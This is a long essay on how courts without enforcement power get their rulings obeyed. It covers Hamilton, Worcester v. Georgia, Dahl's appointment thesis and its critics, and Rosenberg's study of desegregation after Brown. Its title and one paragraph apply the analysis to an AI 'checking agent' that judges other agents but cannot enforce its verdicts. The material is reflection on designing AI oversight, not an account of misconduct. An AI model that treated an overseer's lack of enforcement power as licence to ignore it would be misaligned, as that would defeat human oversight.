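# Courts as a check without purse or sword, and what an AI checking agent without enforcement power could do

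## What courts decide and what they leave to others

Judicial review is the power of a court to declare a law or government act unconstitutional and refuse to give it effect. Courts in much of the Western world now hold this power. They can order a president, a parliament or a governor to stop doing something unlawful, but they have no army to enforce the order and no treasury from which to give money to anyone or withhold it. Other people have to carry out the judges' decisions, and those people often work for the government that has just lost the case.

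Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from the United States, whose constitution does not expressly mention judicial review. Justia's *Judicial Review* concludes that the text is consistent with the power but does not compel it, and credits Chief Justice John Marshall with establishing it anyway. He did so in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). According to the Federal Judicial Center (2020), the federal courts' research and education agency, this was the first case in which the Supreme Court struck down an act of Congress.

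Judges cannot go looking for unlawful acts. Someone has to bring them a case, usually a person whom the government has harmed or is prosecuting, and argue that the law or the official's conduct is unconstitutional. The judges normally issue an opinion and a judgment. The opinion gives their reasons and guides later courts. The judgment, or order, directs somebody to act or to stop acting, such as by releasing a prisoner, admitting a student or no longer enforcing a statute. An appeal court often leaves the court where the case began to put its judgment into effect. The judges then wait for a jailer to release the prisoner or a registrar to enrol the student. If nobody does, the winning party can return and ask the court to do more, including to make a finding of contempt, which can bring fines or jail for disobeying an order.

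### Hamilton's case for a weak court

Alexander Hamilton described this arrangement before it existed, while trying to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the proposed constitution. Opponents had objected to its plan for judges to hold office "during good behaviour", in effect for life unless they misconducted themselves. Hamilton (1788) answered in *The Federalist 78* by comparing what each branch controls. The executive holds the sword, and the legislature commands the purse and writes the rules. The judiciary directs neither sword nor purse, has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and needs the executive's help even to make its judgments effective.

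Hamilton meant this weakness as a reassurance. He argued that judges might occasionally wrong an individual, but that a body with no soldiers and no money could not threaten the liberty of the whole people as long as it stayed truly separate from the other two branches. A court controlled by the executive or the legislature would be dangerous, because its judgments would serve people who do have force or money. He thought courts were always at risk of being overpowered or intimidated, and that permanent tenure was the protection they most needed.

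Hamilton also argued that judges must be able to treat some laws as void, because legislators are agents of the people and the constitution is their commission. An act outside that commission has no force, just as a deputy cannot bind his principal by doing what the principal forbade. When judges cannot reconcile two ordinary statutes, they follow the later one, since it is the latest will of the same authority. When they cannot reconcile a statute with the constitution, they follow the constitution even though it is older, since it comes from a higher authority. Hamilton denied that this sets judges above legislators, and thought it set the people above both.

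One objection to judicial review is that judges may pass off their own preferences as the meaning of the constitution. Hamilton replied that they could do the same with any statute, so the objection, if it worked, would count against having separate judges at all. His reply is a bit quick, because a legislature that dislikes a court's reading of a statute can pass a clearer statute, while overriding a reading of the constitution takes an amendment or different judges.

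Hamilton expected courts to have some effect even without ruling, because legislators who foresaw trouble from the judges would tone down an unjust bill before passing it. But legislators only have reason to do so if they also expect someone to carry out the judges' rulings. Although Hamilton explained why a weak court is harmless, he wrote little about why it would be effective, beyond remarking that the courts' integrity had already earned them the esteem of "the virtuous and disinterested".

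### What a losing government can do

A government that loses a case can respond in roughly five ways. The Federal Judicial Center's *Executive Enforcement of Judicial Orders* recounts two American conflicts that illustrate four of them.

Compliance means doing what a ruling requires, in substance and on time. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas posted the state's National Guard outside Central High School in Little Rock to keep Black students out. A federal court ordered him to stop obstructing the school's desegregation, and he reluctantly withdrew the Guard. Evasion means avoiding a ruling's effect without openly rejecting it, through delay, partial steps or a substitute measure. Faubus later turned to evasion when the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 against the Little Rock school board's attempt to suspend desegregation. He closed the city's public schools, which prevented integration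 without leaving any segregated classrooms for a court to object to.

Open defiance means refusing a ruling and saying so, or acting in plain breach of it. Early in the Civil War, President Abraham Lincoln authorised his commanders to suspend habeas corpus, which lets a judge demand the reasons for someone's detention. Soldiers arrested a Maryland farmer, John Merryman. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered General George Cadwalader to bring him to court, but Cadwalader refused. Taney wrote an opinion that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus and had a copy sent to Lincoln, who kept the suspension in place.

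Two years later Congress came close to an override, in which new legislation or a constitutional amendment lawfully reverses a ruling's policy effect. It gave Lincoln explicit authority to suspend habeas corpus, which Taney had found he lacked. As conditions, it required officials to give the federal courts the names of detainees and to release any prisoner not indicted by the end of the court's term.

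Finally, politicians can target the court itself by shrinking its powers or changing who sits on it. In the years just before *Marbury*, Democratic-Republican anger at the judiciary led Congress to cancel terms of the Supreme Court, according to Teaching American History's *Marbury v. Madison*.

### Worcester v. Georgia

*Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) is the most famous American example of a court that could not enforce its ruling. Georgia defied the Supreme Court and the president did not intervene, though people often tell the story as if the president had defied the Court himself.

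Georgia wanted the land that the Cherokee Nation held within the state's claimed borders. It purported to abolish the Cherokee government and began distributing Cherokee land to white citizens. Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, lived in the Cherokee capital and advised the Nation's leaders on their rights under federal treaties. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* links his influence to a law Georgia then passed, which barred white people from living in Cherokee territory without the state's permission. The act, reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, required them to obtain a licence and take an oath, on pain of at least four years' hard labour. Worcester and a fellow missionary, Elizur Butler, refused, and a Georgia court sentenced them to four years. According to Berutti's *The Cherokee Cases* (1992), they then turned down pardons so that the Supreme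 Court could rule on the law.

Georgia refused to send anyone to argue its side. On 3 March 1832 the Court ruled for the missionaries. Marshall's opinion held broadly that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, that the licence act was void, and that the conviction was "a nullity". The order was much narrower. DocsTeach's *Supreme Court Mandate to Carry the Judgment into Execution*, from the National Archives, reproduces the text for Butler's case. The order reverses the conviction, dismisses Butler from the charge, and directs a special mandate to carry this out to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, not to President Andrew Jackson.

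So the Court was relying on the state courts it had just overruled. The New Republic's *For Their Own Good* relates that one Georgia judge had already announced that he "would disregard" Supreme Court interference in such cases. The Gwinnett court refused to free the men, and the governor, Wilson Lumpkin, backed it. In a letter written days after the ruling, quoted in Turtle Talk's *Justice Breyer and "The Yale Lectures"*, Justice Joseph Story had predicted that Georgia would probably resist and that the president would not interfere.

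Jackson had no order from the Court to disobey. Under the Judiciary Act of 1789, the Court could execute its own judgment only after the lower court had failed to do so, and the justices had recessed until January 1833. Berutti argues that the Court deliberately prepared no mandate for the federal marshals because it expected Jackson to ignore one and wanted to avoid setting a precedent for presidential refusal. That may be right, but the statute and the recess would also explain the omission.

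There is reason to doubt that Andrew Jackson responded to the Supreme Court's ruling in *Worcester v. Georgia* with the famous retort, "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it." Vladeck (2025), in *What Really Happened in Worcester v. Georgia?*, points out that the remark would have made no sense, since neither Jackson nor the federal government was a party to the dispute, which concerned a Georgia criminal statute. There is also no record of the remark from the time, and historians trace it to a book that the newspaper publisher Horace Greeley brought out in 1864, long after Jackson's death. Nobody can prove that he never said it, and he did make a similar point in an April 1832 letter to a friend, calling the decision "still born" and observing that the Court could not "coerce Georgia to yield to its mandate".

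Jackson's critics thought he had a duty to help anyway. The Constitution directs the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". According to the Federal Judicial Center, whether this obliges him to enforce every final judgment is still unresolved.

Political pressure eventually freed the missionaries. In November 1832 South Carolina declared a federal tariff void within its borders. Jackson was now defending federal authority against a rebellious state and wanted to keep Georgia apart from South Carolina, so his administration pressed Georgia to settle. The state repealed the law in December, Worcester and Butler gave up their case, and Lumpkin released them in January 1833, about ten months after the Court had ordered them freed. He did so as an act of clemency, without accepting Marshall's reasoning.

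The decision did not help the Cherokees at the time. Georgia went on taking their land, a dissident Cherokee faction signed a removal treaty in 1835, and in 1838 the US Army forced almost all of them west on what became known as the Trail of Tears. But in the second half of the twentieth century the Supreme Court revived Marshall's account of tribal sovereignty, and the New Georgia Encyclopedia describes the decision as the Indian nations' most powerful legal weapon against state encroachment since then.

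### Why governments obey at all

Governments that dislike a ruling could do nothing and wait, as Georgia did, but they rarely do. The Federal Judicial Center describes the American cases of defiance as exceptions and says people have respected judicial decisions in nearly all cases. That is a broad judgment from an agency of the courts, not a count, but political scientists start from much the same observation. Vanberg (2004), in *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency*, calls the influence of constitutional courts a puzzle, because most of them have few means of forcing compliance and governing majorities are strongly tempted to evade rulings they dislike.

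Some of this obedience may arise because judges avoid giving orders that they expect a government to ignore. In 1831, a year before *Worcester*, the Cherokee Nation asked the Supreme Court to block Georgia's laws directly. The Court dismissed the case, holding that the Nation was not a "foreign state" and so could not sue there. The House of Representatives was then considering a bill to end the Court's power to review state court rulings, and Berutti argues that Marshall gave up the Cherokees' claim to save that power. Berutti infers this motive, but if he is right, the case produced no disobedience only because the Court ordered nothing. Robert Dahl also found that the Court seldom stays at odds for long with the lawmakers who choose its members, which would make clashes rarer.

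Neither point explains why a governor like Faubus, who plainly wanted to keep Black students out of Central High, withdrew his soldiers when a judge ordered him to. Vanberg reviews several proposals about where a court's authority comes from. Parties that expect to lose office some day may want an independent court to be there when they are in opposition. A court may also help parties out of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating although both would do better if neither cheated. Or legislators may learn something useful from having judges review their laws. Vanberg's own answer rests on public support for the court and on how likely the public is to notice evasion. The puzzle matters for a checking agent, an AI agent that judges another agent's conduct. If it cannot stop what it condemns, its verdicts will matter only where someone more powerful has a reason to act on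 them.

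## How long a court can differ from the lawmakers who choose its members

The president nominates the justices of the US Supreme Court and the Senate confirms them, so the politicians whom the Court restrains also choose its members. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957) that a court chosen this way will rarely oppose those politicians for long. He was answering people who saw the Court as a protector of minorities against tyrannical majorities. He pointed out that such a court would be odd in a democracy, since it would let minorities overrule majorities, and tried to show that the Court had seldom done this.

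### Dahl's argument from appointments

To find out whether the Court had defied majorities, Dahl needed to know what majorities had wanted, but there is no direct record of this for most of American history. Opinion polls were still fairly new in 1957, and a vote for a candidate shows little about the voter's view of any one policy. Dahl instead relied on the fact that every federal law the Court had struck down had first won a majority of those voting in the House and in the Senate, and the president's formal approval. He called this combination a lawmaking majority and treated it as equivalent to a national majority, on what he admitted were "somewhat uncertain grounds".

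Congress is a less reliable measure of what the public wanted than of the opposition the Court faced. In 1957 most Black southerners could not vote, so Congress hardly represented them. But a court without purse or sword has to deal with whoever holds office, whether or not they represent the country well.

Dahl calculated that the Court had gained a new justice every 22 months on average over its whole history. A president could therefore expect to make about two appointments in one four-year term and four or more in two terms. When the justices often divide five to four, two new votes can be enough to change the result. Presidents also had a good idea of their nominees' views, because most justices had been in public life and had taken sides on the major issues of the day. A president would seldom nominate an opponent, and the Senate would seldom confirm someone whose views clearly conflicted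 with those of its majority.

About one in five gaps between appointments lasted less than a year, more than half less than two years, and roughly three-quarters less than three. The longest ran from 1811 to 1823. Still, Dahl thought the average gap was short enough to keep the Court's views close to those of the lawmakers, and that it would be unrealistic to expect the justices to block a major policy for "more than a few years at most".

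From this he predicted that the Court would do worst against a determined and lasting majority on a policy that the majority cared about. It would do best against a weak majority, one that had already lost power, was about to break up, or had never felt strongly about the law in question.

The obvious counterexample was President Franklin Roosevelt's fight with the Court over the New Deal, his programme of economic recovery and reform in the 1930s. Justices appointed by earlier presidents struck down one New Deal measure after another, and in 1937 Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add more justices, a proposal known as court-packing. Congress did not pass it, but Roosevelt had appointed five justices by the end of his second term, and nine in all. He had to wait four years for his first vacancy. Dahl put the odds against so long a wait at about four to one, and thought the fight would never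 have happened with average luck.

### What Congress did after losing

Dahl's evidence was a list of 78 cases in which the Court had held 86 provisions of federal law unconstitutional. In about half of them, the law was more than four years old when the Court ruled, so the majority that passed it might no longer have existed. In the other 38 cases, the Court was probably opposing a majority that still existed. Twelve of these concerned the New Deal.

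He sorted the 38 by how much the policy mattered to the lawmakers and looked at what Congress and the president did next:

| What followed the ruling | Major policy | Minor policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress and the president reversed the policy result | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| No action | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Mixed or unclear | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 15 | 38 |

Congress mostly let the Court have its way on minor matters. One of the New Deal cases, for example, was about a type of veterans' insurance with only 29 policies outstanding. On major matters the lawmakers usually got what they wanted in the end, though sometimes by reaching the same policy through a different legal route rather than by persuading the Court that it had misread the Constitution.

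The six remaining major cases are also weak evidence that the Court can hold out against lawmakers. Two concerned laws punishing former supporters of the Confederacy, and the laws' backers in Congress were already losing control of national politics. Two concerned wartime price controls that expired three days after the ruling. One exempted stock dividends from income tax, but a year later Congress taxed the actual income from such stock. The sixth was *Schechter Poultry* (1935), which struck down the New Deal's industry-wide "codes of fair competition". The law behind the codes was due to expire in three weeks, and Dahl says Roosevelt and his advisers were relieved to be rid of a policy that had begun to embarrass them.

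These figures are less solid than they look, partly because they depend heavily on which policies Dahl called major. He conceded that he had to classify some of them "rather arbitrarily". His reasoning may also be circular. Lawmakers' efforts to restore a law are a natural sign that they cared about it, and if those efforts influenced which laws Dahl called major, then his finding that lawmakers nearly always fought for major laws partly follows from how he sorted them. Funston reused Dahl's data in *The Supreme Court and Critical Elections* (1975) but refused to use this distinction, because he was persuaded by critics of similar distinctions Dahl had made elsewhere. Dahl's one independent check was how quickly challenges reached the Court, which he expected to be faster for important laws. Outside the New Deal, 11 of the 15 major cases arrived within two years of enactment, compared with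 2 of the 11 minor ones.

There were also fewer separate disputes than cases. Of the ten older major rulings that Congress reversed, it overcame four in less than a year. The other six took long struggles but concerned only three policies: the income tax, compensation for injured dock workers, and child labour.

### The child labour cases

Dahl called the two child labour cases the most effective battle the Court ever waged against legislative policymakers. In 1916, under President Woodrow Wilson, Congress passed a law against child labour based on its constitutional power to regulate commerce between the states. The Court struck it down by five votes to four in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918). One of the five was James McReynolds, a Wilson appointee, and the law would have survived if he had voted the other way.

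Congress immediately tried again through its power to tax, and in 1922 the Court struck down that law too. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment. Several state legislatures quickly endorsed it, but resistance grew in the others, and the amendment never won the three-quarters of the states it needed. In 1938, with Roosevelt in office, Congress passed new legislation, which the Court upheld in *United States v. Darby* (1941), ending a struggle that had lasted a quarter of a century.

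Dahl's table correctly includes these two among the 17 cases in which the lawmakers prevailed. But a child who was ten at the time of the 1918 ruling was 33 when the Court gave way, so the change came too late for most of the children whom the 1916 law would have protected.

The Court caused only part of the delay. After 1922 the amendment failed in the states, and the next child labour statute did not come for sixteen years. The Court had moved the dispute from Congress, where supporters of the policy had a majority, to the amendment process, where they needed much more than a majority. Opponents then only had to block the amendment in enough state legislatures. A court can cause considerable delay this way without being strong, as long as lawmakers accept that they have to start again through a harder process.

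The lawmakers had little choice but to accept the ruling in this case. The Court did not need a jailer to release a prisoner, as it had in *Worcester v. Georgia*. A ban on child labour depends on courts to punish employers who break it, and judges could decline to do so. A review of later work on Dahl in the Claremont Review of Books makes the general point that "strike down" is misleading, because a court can only declare that courts may not apply a statute. Such a declaration is enough to stop many statutes from being enforced.

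The Court also struck down Congress's compensation law for dock workers in 1920 and its replacement in 1924, then upheld a third version in 1932. Congress needed eighteen years and a constitutional amendment to overcome the Court's ruling against the income tax. Dahl thought none of this history supported the view that the Court guards fundamental rights, and he asked whether anyone still believed in a natural right to employ children in mills and mines.

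### Approval as the Court's main product

A Court that seldom stops a majority for good can still be useful to that majority. Dahl argued that the Court's main task is to "confer legitimacy on the fundamental policies of the successful coalition". Americans treat the Court's reading of the Constitution as having special authority, so when the justices uphold a disputed law, its opponents can still call it unwise but find it harder to call it illegitimate.

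In Dahl's account, the Court is part of the ruling alliance and has some influence within it. He compared it to a powerful committee chairman in Congress, who cannot block what the rest of the leadership firmly agrees on but can often decide when and how it happens. The Court can sometimes go further when the alliance is divided, if the ruling fits norms that many political leaders already hold. Dahl explained the school desegregation rulings of the 1950s this way. But a Court that flagrantly opposes the alliance's main policies endangers the authority that makes it useful. He named *Dred Scott* (1857), in which the Court sided with slaveholders, and the early New Deal cases as disasters of this sort.

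Dahl found that by 1957 the Court had never struck down a federal law under the First Amendment, which protects speech, religion, the press and assembly. He found fewer than ten cases in which it had used the Fourth to Seventh Amendments to protect liberties that might be called basic against Congress. He also found about fifteen in which it had used the Constitution to protect a privileged group at the expense of a weaker one, such as slaveholders against slaves or employers against wage earners.

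The claim about legitimacy is the least tested part of Dahl's article. He says the Court mainly legitimizes laws, but he counted only laws that it struck down, so his data contain no examples of this. Keith Whittington, a political scientist then at Princeton, later filled this gap by cataloguing every case from 1789 to 2018 in which the Court seriously considered whether Congress had exceeded its constitutional powers, including those that Congress won (*A New Database of Cases Reviewing the Constitutionality of Federal Laws*, 2019). Out of 1,308 cases, the Court upheld the law in 963, or about 74%, and struck down or narrowed it in 345 (Levinson, *Mastering the Cases and Delineating the Role of the Supreme Court*, 2020). *Repugnant Laws* (2020), a review in The American Interest of the book that Whittington wrote from the data, quotes his finding that even in its most active periods the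 Court was more likely to uphold a law than to strike it down.

Counting the laws a court upheld, as well as those it struck down, can change how a period looks. A count of only the laws struck down would record 1803 as a defeat for Congress because of *Marbury v. Madison*, although the provision struck down in that case was, as Levinson points out, remarkably unimportant. A week later, in *Stuart v. Laird*, the Court upheld a law by which President Thomas Jefferson's allies in Congress had abolished a whole tier of courts and removed the judges whom their opponents had just appointed.

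The 74% success rate does not measure how free Congress was, because the 1,308 cases are not a random sample of laws. People tend to litigate where they have some hope of winning, and lawmakers may drop a bill that they expect the Court to reject, as Hamilton had hoped. A ruling that upholds a law also may not make anyone accept it. Levinson notes that Lincoln never asked the Court to declare secession illegal, presumably because South Carolina would have ignored the answer. He says legitimacy requires actual acceptance by the people at whom the ruling is aimed. Whittington's count shows that the Court mostly upholds what Congress does, but no count of cases can show whether the losing side comes to accept the laws it upholds.

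### What Dahl left out

Dahl's list also ended just before the Court began striking down federal laws more often. Casper (1976), in *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making*, found 28 more cases between 1958 and 1974 in which the Court held federal legislation unconstitutional. That is about one every seven months, compared with about one every two years for Dahl's 78 cases. Many of the new decisions protected the kinds of people Dahl had found the Court neglecting. The Court struck down laws that took away people's citizenship, restrictions on members of the Communist Party, and a rule that made it harder for women in the armed forces to claim benefits for their families. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a federal law on foreign political mail under the First Amendment.

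So Dahl's generalisation about rights was out of date within about a decade, but his claim about power held up better. Several of the anti-communist provisions came from a 1950 law, passed at the height of the fear of communism by a majority that had since faded. When the Court obstructed something current lawmakers wanted, they could still respond quickly. In December 1970 it held that Congress could not lower the voting age to 18 for state elections, and by the following July a constitutional amendment had lowered it.

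Casper's other objection was that Dahl had ignored most of the Court's work. Judges can change a policy by interpreting a statute, without striking it down. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), one of Casper's examples, the Court read the draft exemption for religious objectors broadly enough to cover men without a conventional belief in God. Congress can answer such a ruling with a clearer statute if it has the votes. *The Supreme Court as a Symbol in the Culture War* (Whittington 2021) shows that justices have long made a habit of carving exceptions into laws, or reducing them to very little, to keep Congress within constitutional limits without saying that it had crossed them.

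Cases like these are one reason scholars disagree about how many federal laws the Court has struck down. Whittington's list is much longer than the standard one, which the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin began in the early 1950s. Whittington includes rulings that stopped the government from applying a provision in particular circumstances but left it otherwise in force, as well as obscure cases that the standard list's compilers probably missed.

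Dahl also left out state laws, which is a large omission. The rulings on school prayer and fair electoral districts, and most of the desegregation rulings, were directed at states or localities. Funston defended the exclusion, arguing that a case about a state law cannot show whether the Court is defying a national majority. That seems right, but Casper was asking how much national policy the Court makes, and it makes a lot when one ruling changes the law in dozens of states, whether or not anyone in Washington objects.

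Dahl partly conceded this, writing that the Court is most effective when it sets limits for officials, agencies, state governments or regions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, quoted by Levinson, thought the country would survive if the Court lost its power to strike down acts of Congress, but that the Union would be in danger if it could not strike down state laws. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books says the Court's principal role has been to enforce the will of dominant national groups against dominant groups in particular states, usually in the South. The Court can do this only if the national groups want the ruling enforced. In *Worcester*, the president did not want it enforced, and the missionaries stayed in prison.

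### Turnover or caution

Dahl's critics have also argued about why the Court and the lawmakers so rarely clash. Dahl showed that the Court seldom succeeds in blocking a lawmaking majority. Funston thought this understated the case, and argued that the Court seldom even tries, except around a realigning election. In such an election, large groups of voters change their party loyalties for the long term and bring a new coalition to power. For some years afterwards, the new coalition faces justices the old one chose. The conflict dies down once the new coalition has appointed enough justices of its own. Funston looked, for instance, at when a new coalition made its fifth appointment, which gives it a majority of the nine seats.

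This fits the 1930s very well but relies too heavily on them. Funston covered 1801 to 1969 and identified four critical periods, but admitted in a note that most of the relevant cases fell in one of them, 1928 to 1936. He argued that by then Congress was passing many more laws and the Court was hearing more cases, so it had more opportunities to strike laws down. That explanation makes the New Deal look less unusual, but it does not provide a second good example.

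Dahl's and Funston's arguments both relied on justices agreeing with the politicians who appointed them, and Dahl assumed that justices vote for the policies they sincerely prefer. Epstein, Knight and Martin (2001), in *The Supreme Court as a Strategic National Policy Maker*, accepted that the Court is usually in step with the elected branches but doubted that shared views were the main reason. Justices want their decisions to last, and Congress and the president can undo those decisions or retaliate. So justices who disagree with lawmakers may still do best by ruling close to what the lawmakers will tolerate.

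The two explanations make different predictions when a Court's members disagree with Congress and nobody has retired. If only turnover brings the Court into line, the justices should keep striking down laws until they are replaced, but if they are strategic, they should give way while still in their seats. In the spring of 1937 the Court began upholding major New Deal laws, several months before Roosevelt's first appointee joined it. Lindquist (2023), in *Repugnant Laws*, another review of Whittington's book, calls this a strategic retreat after the threat of court-packing. The shift is hard to explain through appointments that had not happened yet, though it is only one episode and historians still argue about what motivated the justices.

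Under either explanation, the justices will issue few rulings that the lawmakers hate, so a government can have an excellent record of compliance even if it has rarely been tempted to disobey.

Whittington doubts that lawmakers usually have a single set of views for the justices to share. Parties are coalitions, and many members of Congress vote for a bill out of loyalty or in return for a favour. So the Court can strike down a fairly recent law, passed by the same party that appointed the justices, without much of a fight. For example, the income tax that the Court struck down in 1895 had divided the Democrats who passed it. Whittington says the justices have a "band of indifference", within which politicians do not care enough to stop them.

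Reviewers disagree about how far Whittington's book undermines Dahl's thesis. Lindquist reads it as showing that the thesis was at best "time bound", because there is no clear evidence that the Court strikes down older laws more readily than newer ones. The Claremont reviewer reads the book as broadly confirming Dahl, and says that most of the laws struck down were old. Both claims about the laws' ages could be true. Most laws in force at any moment are old, so most of those struck down could be old even if the Court were no more likely to strike down an old law than a new one. Dahl's prediction was about that likelihood, so Lindquist's reading counts against him on this point.

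### Slower turnover since 1957

Dahl's argument depends on regular vacancies, which have become less frequent since 1975. Between March 1957, when the last justice Dahl could have counted took his seat, and December 1975, ten more justices joined the Court, about one every 22 months. Only fifteen joined between then and June 2022, about one every 37 months. President Jimmy Carter served a full term without appointing a justice, and no new justice joined between August 1994 and September 2005.

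At the newer pace, a president can expect about 1.3 appointments per term instead of 2.2, and replacing five justices would take over fifteen years instead of about nine. Luck also matters more. If vacancies arrived at random at a constant rate, the chance of a four-year term without any would be e^(−48/22), or about 11%, at Dahl's pace and e^(−48/37), or about 27%, at the newer one. Real vacancies are more clustered than this. Donald Trump filled three seats in his first term, while Barack Obama filled two in eight years, partly because the Senate refused to consider his nominee in 2016.

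The average also doesn't show whether new justices differ from the ones they replace, and an appointment moves the Court only if they do. Dahl had less reason to worry about this. Justices can choose when to retire, and some now seem to wait for a president who will replace them with someone similar. Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer each retired under a president of the same party as the one who appointed them, Republican for Kennedy and Democratic for Breyer. A party could win several elections and fill several seats without gaining a vote on the Court.

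Dahl's other mechanism, Congress's ability to pass another law, has also weakened. The Claremont reviewer thinks the Court now rewrites statutes, confident that Congress will do nothing about it. In 2013 the Court struck down the formula in the Voting Rights Act that determined which states needed federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress had renewed the act in 2006 with no opposing votes in the Senate, but it has not restored the formula. Levinson gives another example, *Citizens United* (2010), which freed corporations to spend money on election campaigns. He reports that roughly 90% of people polled opposed the decision and that attempts to overturn it failed.

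Dahl's method would have excluded both cases because the laws were more than four years old. In a sense the cases support him, since he expected the Court to prevail against majorities that no longer exist. But he had in mind laws that few people missed. If Congress is too divided to pass a replacement, almost any majority becomes a past majority soon after it legislates, and the Court can make the final decision on matters that people care about a great deal.

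Baumgardner and TerBeek (2022), in *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court*, conclude that Dahl's views of the Court are "no longer defensible" and urge political scientists to move beyond his article. They cite work on Congress's declining capacity, on party majorities that can never count on surviving the next election, and on the conservative legal movement, which has spent decades developing lawyers and ideas. Dahl, by contrast, described stable alliances that held power for a generation and appointed justices throughout that time. The Claremont reviewer likewise sees no dominant coalition behind or against today's moderately conservative Court, and adds that its main antagonist is now the president. Dahl's and Whittington's tables cover laws that Congress passed, so they contain little about what happens when judges rule against a president acting on his own.

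Whittington gave the change less weight, writing in 2021 that it was "not evident" that the Court mattered more politically than it used to. He suggested that its value as a symbol did much to explain the fights over appointments. He still expected the Court to side with any majority that lasted long enough, and thought it was safest when it avoided the issues majorities cared about most.

Dahl's claim holds if a majority is united and keeps power for long enough. Such a majority can still choose the justices and rewrite the laws, and the Court has never held out against one indefinitely. Dahl's "few years at most" was already too short in the case of child labour, and it is a poor guide to a period when vacancies are rarer and neither party keeps control for long. Whittington's count makes Dahl's view that the Court mainly lends legitimacy to those in power more plausible, but does not prove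 it. Dahl's figures also do not measure disobedience. When the lawmakers in his cases lost, they passed another law, proposed an amendment or waited for a vacancy, and they treated the ruling as binding in the meantime.

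## What must happen after a ruling for it to take effect

Judges could block most of the laws in Dahl's cases themselves by refusing to apply them. Getting people to start doing something new is harder, because judges then depend on people who don't work for the court. If they hold that a white school must admit Black children, a school board has to change its enrolment rules, a principal has to let the children in, and the police may have to hold back a crowd.

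In *The Hollow Hope* (1991; third edition 2023), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg studied what followed rulings of this kind. He concluded that American courts can rarely produce significant social reform without help from others, which he calls the constrained court view. His opponents held a dynamic court view, in which judges can push through reforms that elected politicians have refused. In *Do Courts Matter?* (1992), a review of the first edition, Carter compares the justices in this conventional view to people riding in a train's engine and choosing the track.

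In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, a reply to his critics, Rosenberg stresses that he defines significant social reform narrowly. It must bring basic goods, such as equal treatment, political participation or income, to large groups who lacked them, and do so nationwide. A lawsuit that changes how one agency works does not count. Rosenberg accepts that courts matter in many other ways. For example, product liability cases have changed what Americans can buy and how safe it is, and courts can block reforms by striking down statutes.

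### Rosenberg's constraints and conditions

Rosenberg argues that three constraints hold courts back, according to *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts* (Dixon, 2024), a review of the third edition of his book. First, the Constitution contains a limited set of rights. It doesn't include a right to a job, health care, decent housing or clean air (Rosenberg, *Courting Disaster*, 2006), so someone who asks a court for one of these has little to argue from. Second, judges are not fully independent of politicians, who appoint them and can retaliate against them. Third, courts lack the tools to develop policies and carry them out.

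Politicians can loosen the limits on rights and judicial independence. When Congress writes a right into a statute, judges no longer have to stretch the Constitution to find it, and they have less reason to fear retaliation for enforcing it. But someone still has to carry out the ruling. Rosenberg gives four conditions that can make this happen, and one may be enough. Other people may reward those who comply, or they may penalize those who refuse. Private businesses may be able to supply what the ruling allows through the market. Or the officials responsible may be willing to comply and use the ruling as cover. For example, a school superintendent who favours desegregation but fears the voters can tell them that a judge left him no choice.

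A court can provide cover by itself, but this only helps officials who are already willing. Rewards, penalties and markets come from elsewhere.

### Southern schools after Brown

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional, but it did not decide on a remedy until a year later. In that second ruling, known as *Brown II*, the Court sent the cases back to the lower federal courts and told them to have the children admitted "with all deliberate speed". The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which represented the families, had wanted a deadline no later than September 1956. Chief Justice Earl Warren had asked a lawyer for South Carolina whether his side would make an honest attempt to conform to a desegregation order. The lawyer told him to leave out the word "honest" and said that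 his side would not conform.

The table follows the counts that Rosenberg collected for the eleven states of the former Confederacy.

| School year | Black children in school with white children | What had recently changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% | *Brown* (May 1954) |
| 1955–56 | 0.12% | *Brown II* (May 1955) |
| 1956–57 to 1960–61 | 0.13% to 0.16% | |
| 1961–62 | 0.24% | |
| 1962–63 | 0.45% | |
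| 1963–64 | 1.2% | |
| 1964–65 | 2.3% | Civil Rights Act (July 1964) |
| 1965–66 | 6.1% | Federal school funding act (April 1965) |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% | |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% | *Green v. County School Board* (May 1968) |
| 1970–71 | 85.9% | *Alexander v. Holmes County* (October 1969) |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% | |

The 1.2% in 1963–64 was 34,109 children, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a federal fact-finding agency. Most of them were in Texas and Tennessee. In the other nine states, the share was below 0.5%. The measure is also generous, because it includes children in schools with only a few white pupils.

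Rosenberg (2006), in *Tilting at Windmills*, finds that nearly everyone whose help the Court needed to carry out *Brown* opposed the ruling. In 1956, 101 members of Congress signed a declaration attacking *Brown* and promising to use all lawful means to reverse it. By 1957, Southern states had adopted at least 136 new segregation laws and constitutional amendments. State judges, chosen locally, often shared the views of their white neighbours and could let a case drag on for years. Black families who tried to use their new right risked losing their jobs or being attacked. President Dwight Eisenhower never used his prestige to support the decision.

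Desegregation went further in the border states, such as Maryland and Missouri, which had also segregated their schools. About half of the Black children there were in school with white children by 1964, and Washington, D.C., had reached 97% by 1956–57. Southern School News (1963), which surveyed the whole region, found 314,571 Black pupils in classes with white pupils, but only 30,798 of them in the South. So the same ruling, with the same vague timetable, had changed many schools where officials were less determined to resist. This fits Rosenberg's view that local politics decided the result, but it also means that *Brown* had a substantial effect before Congress acted.

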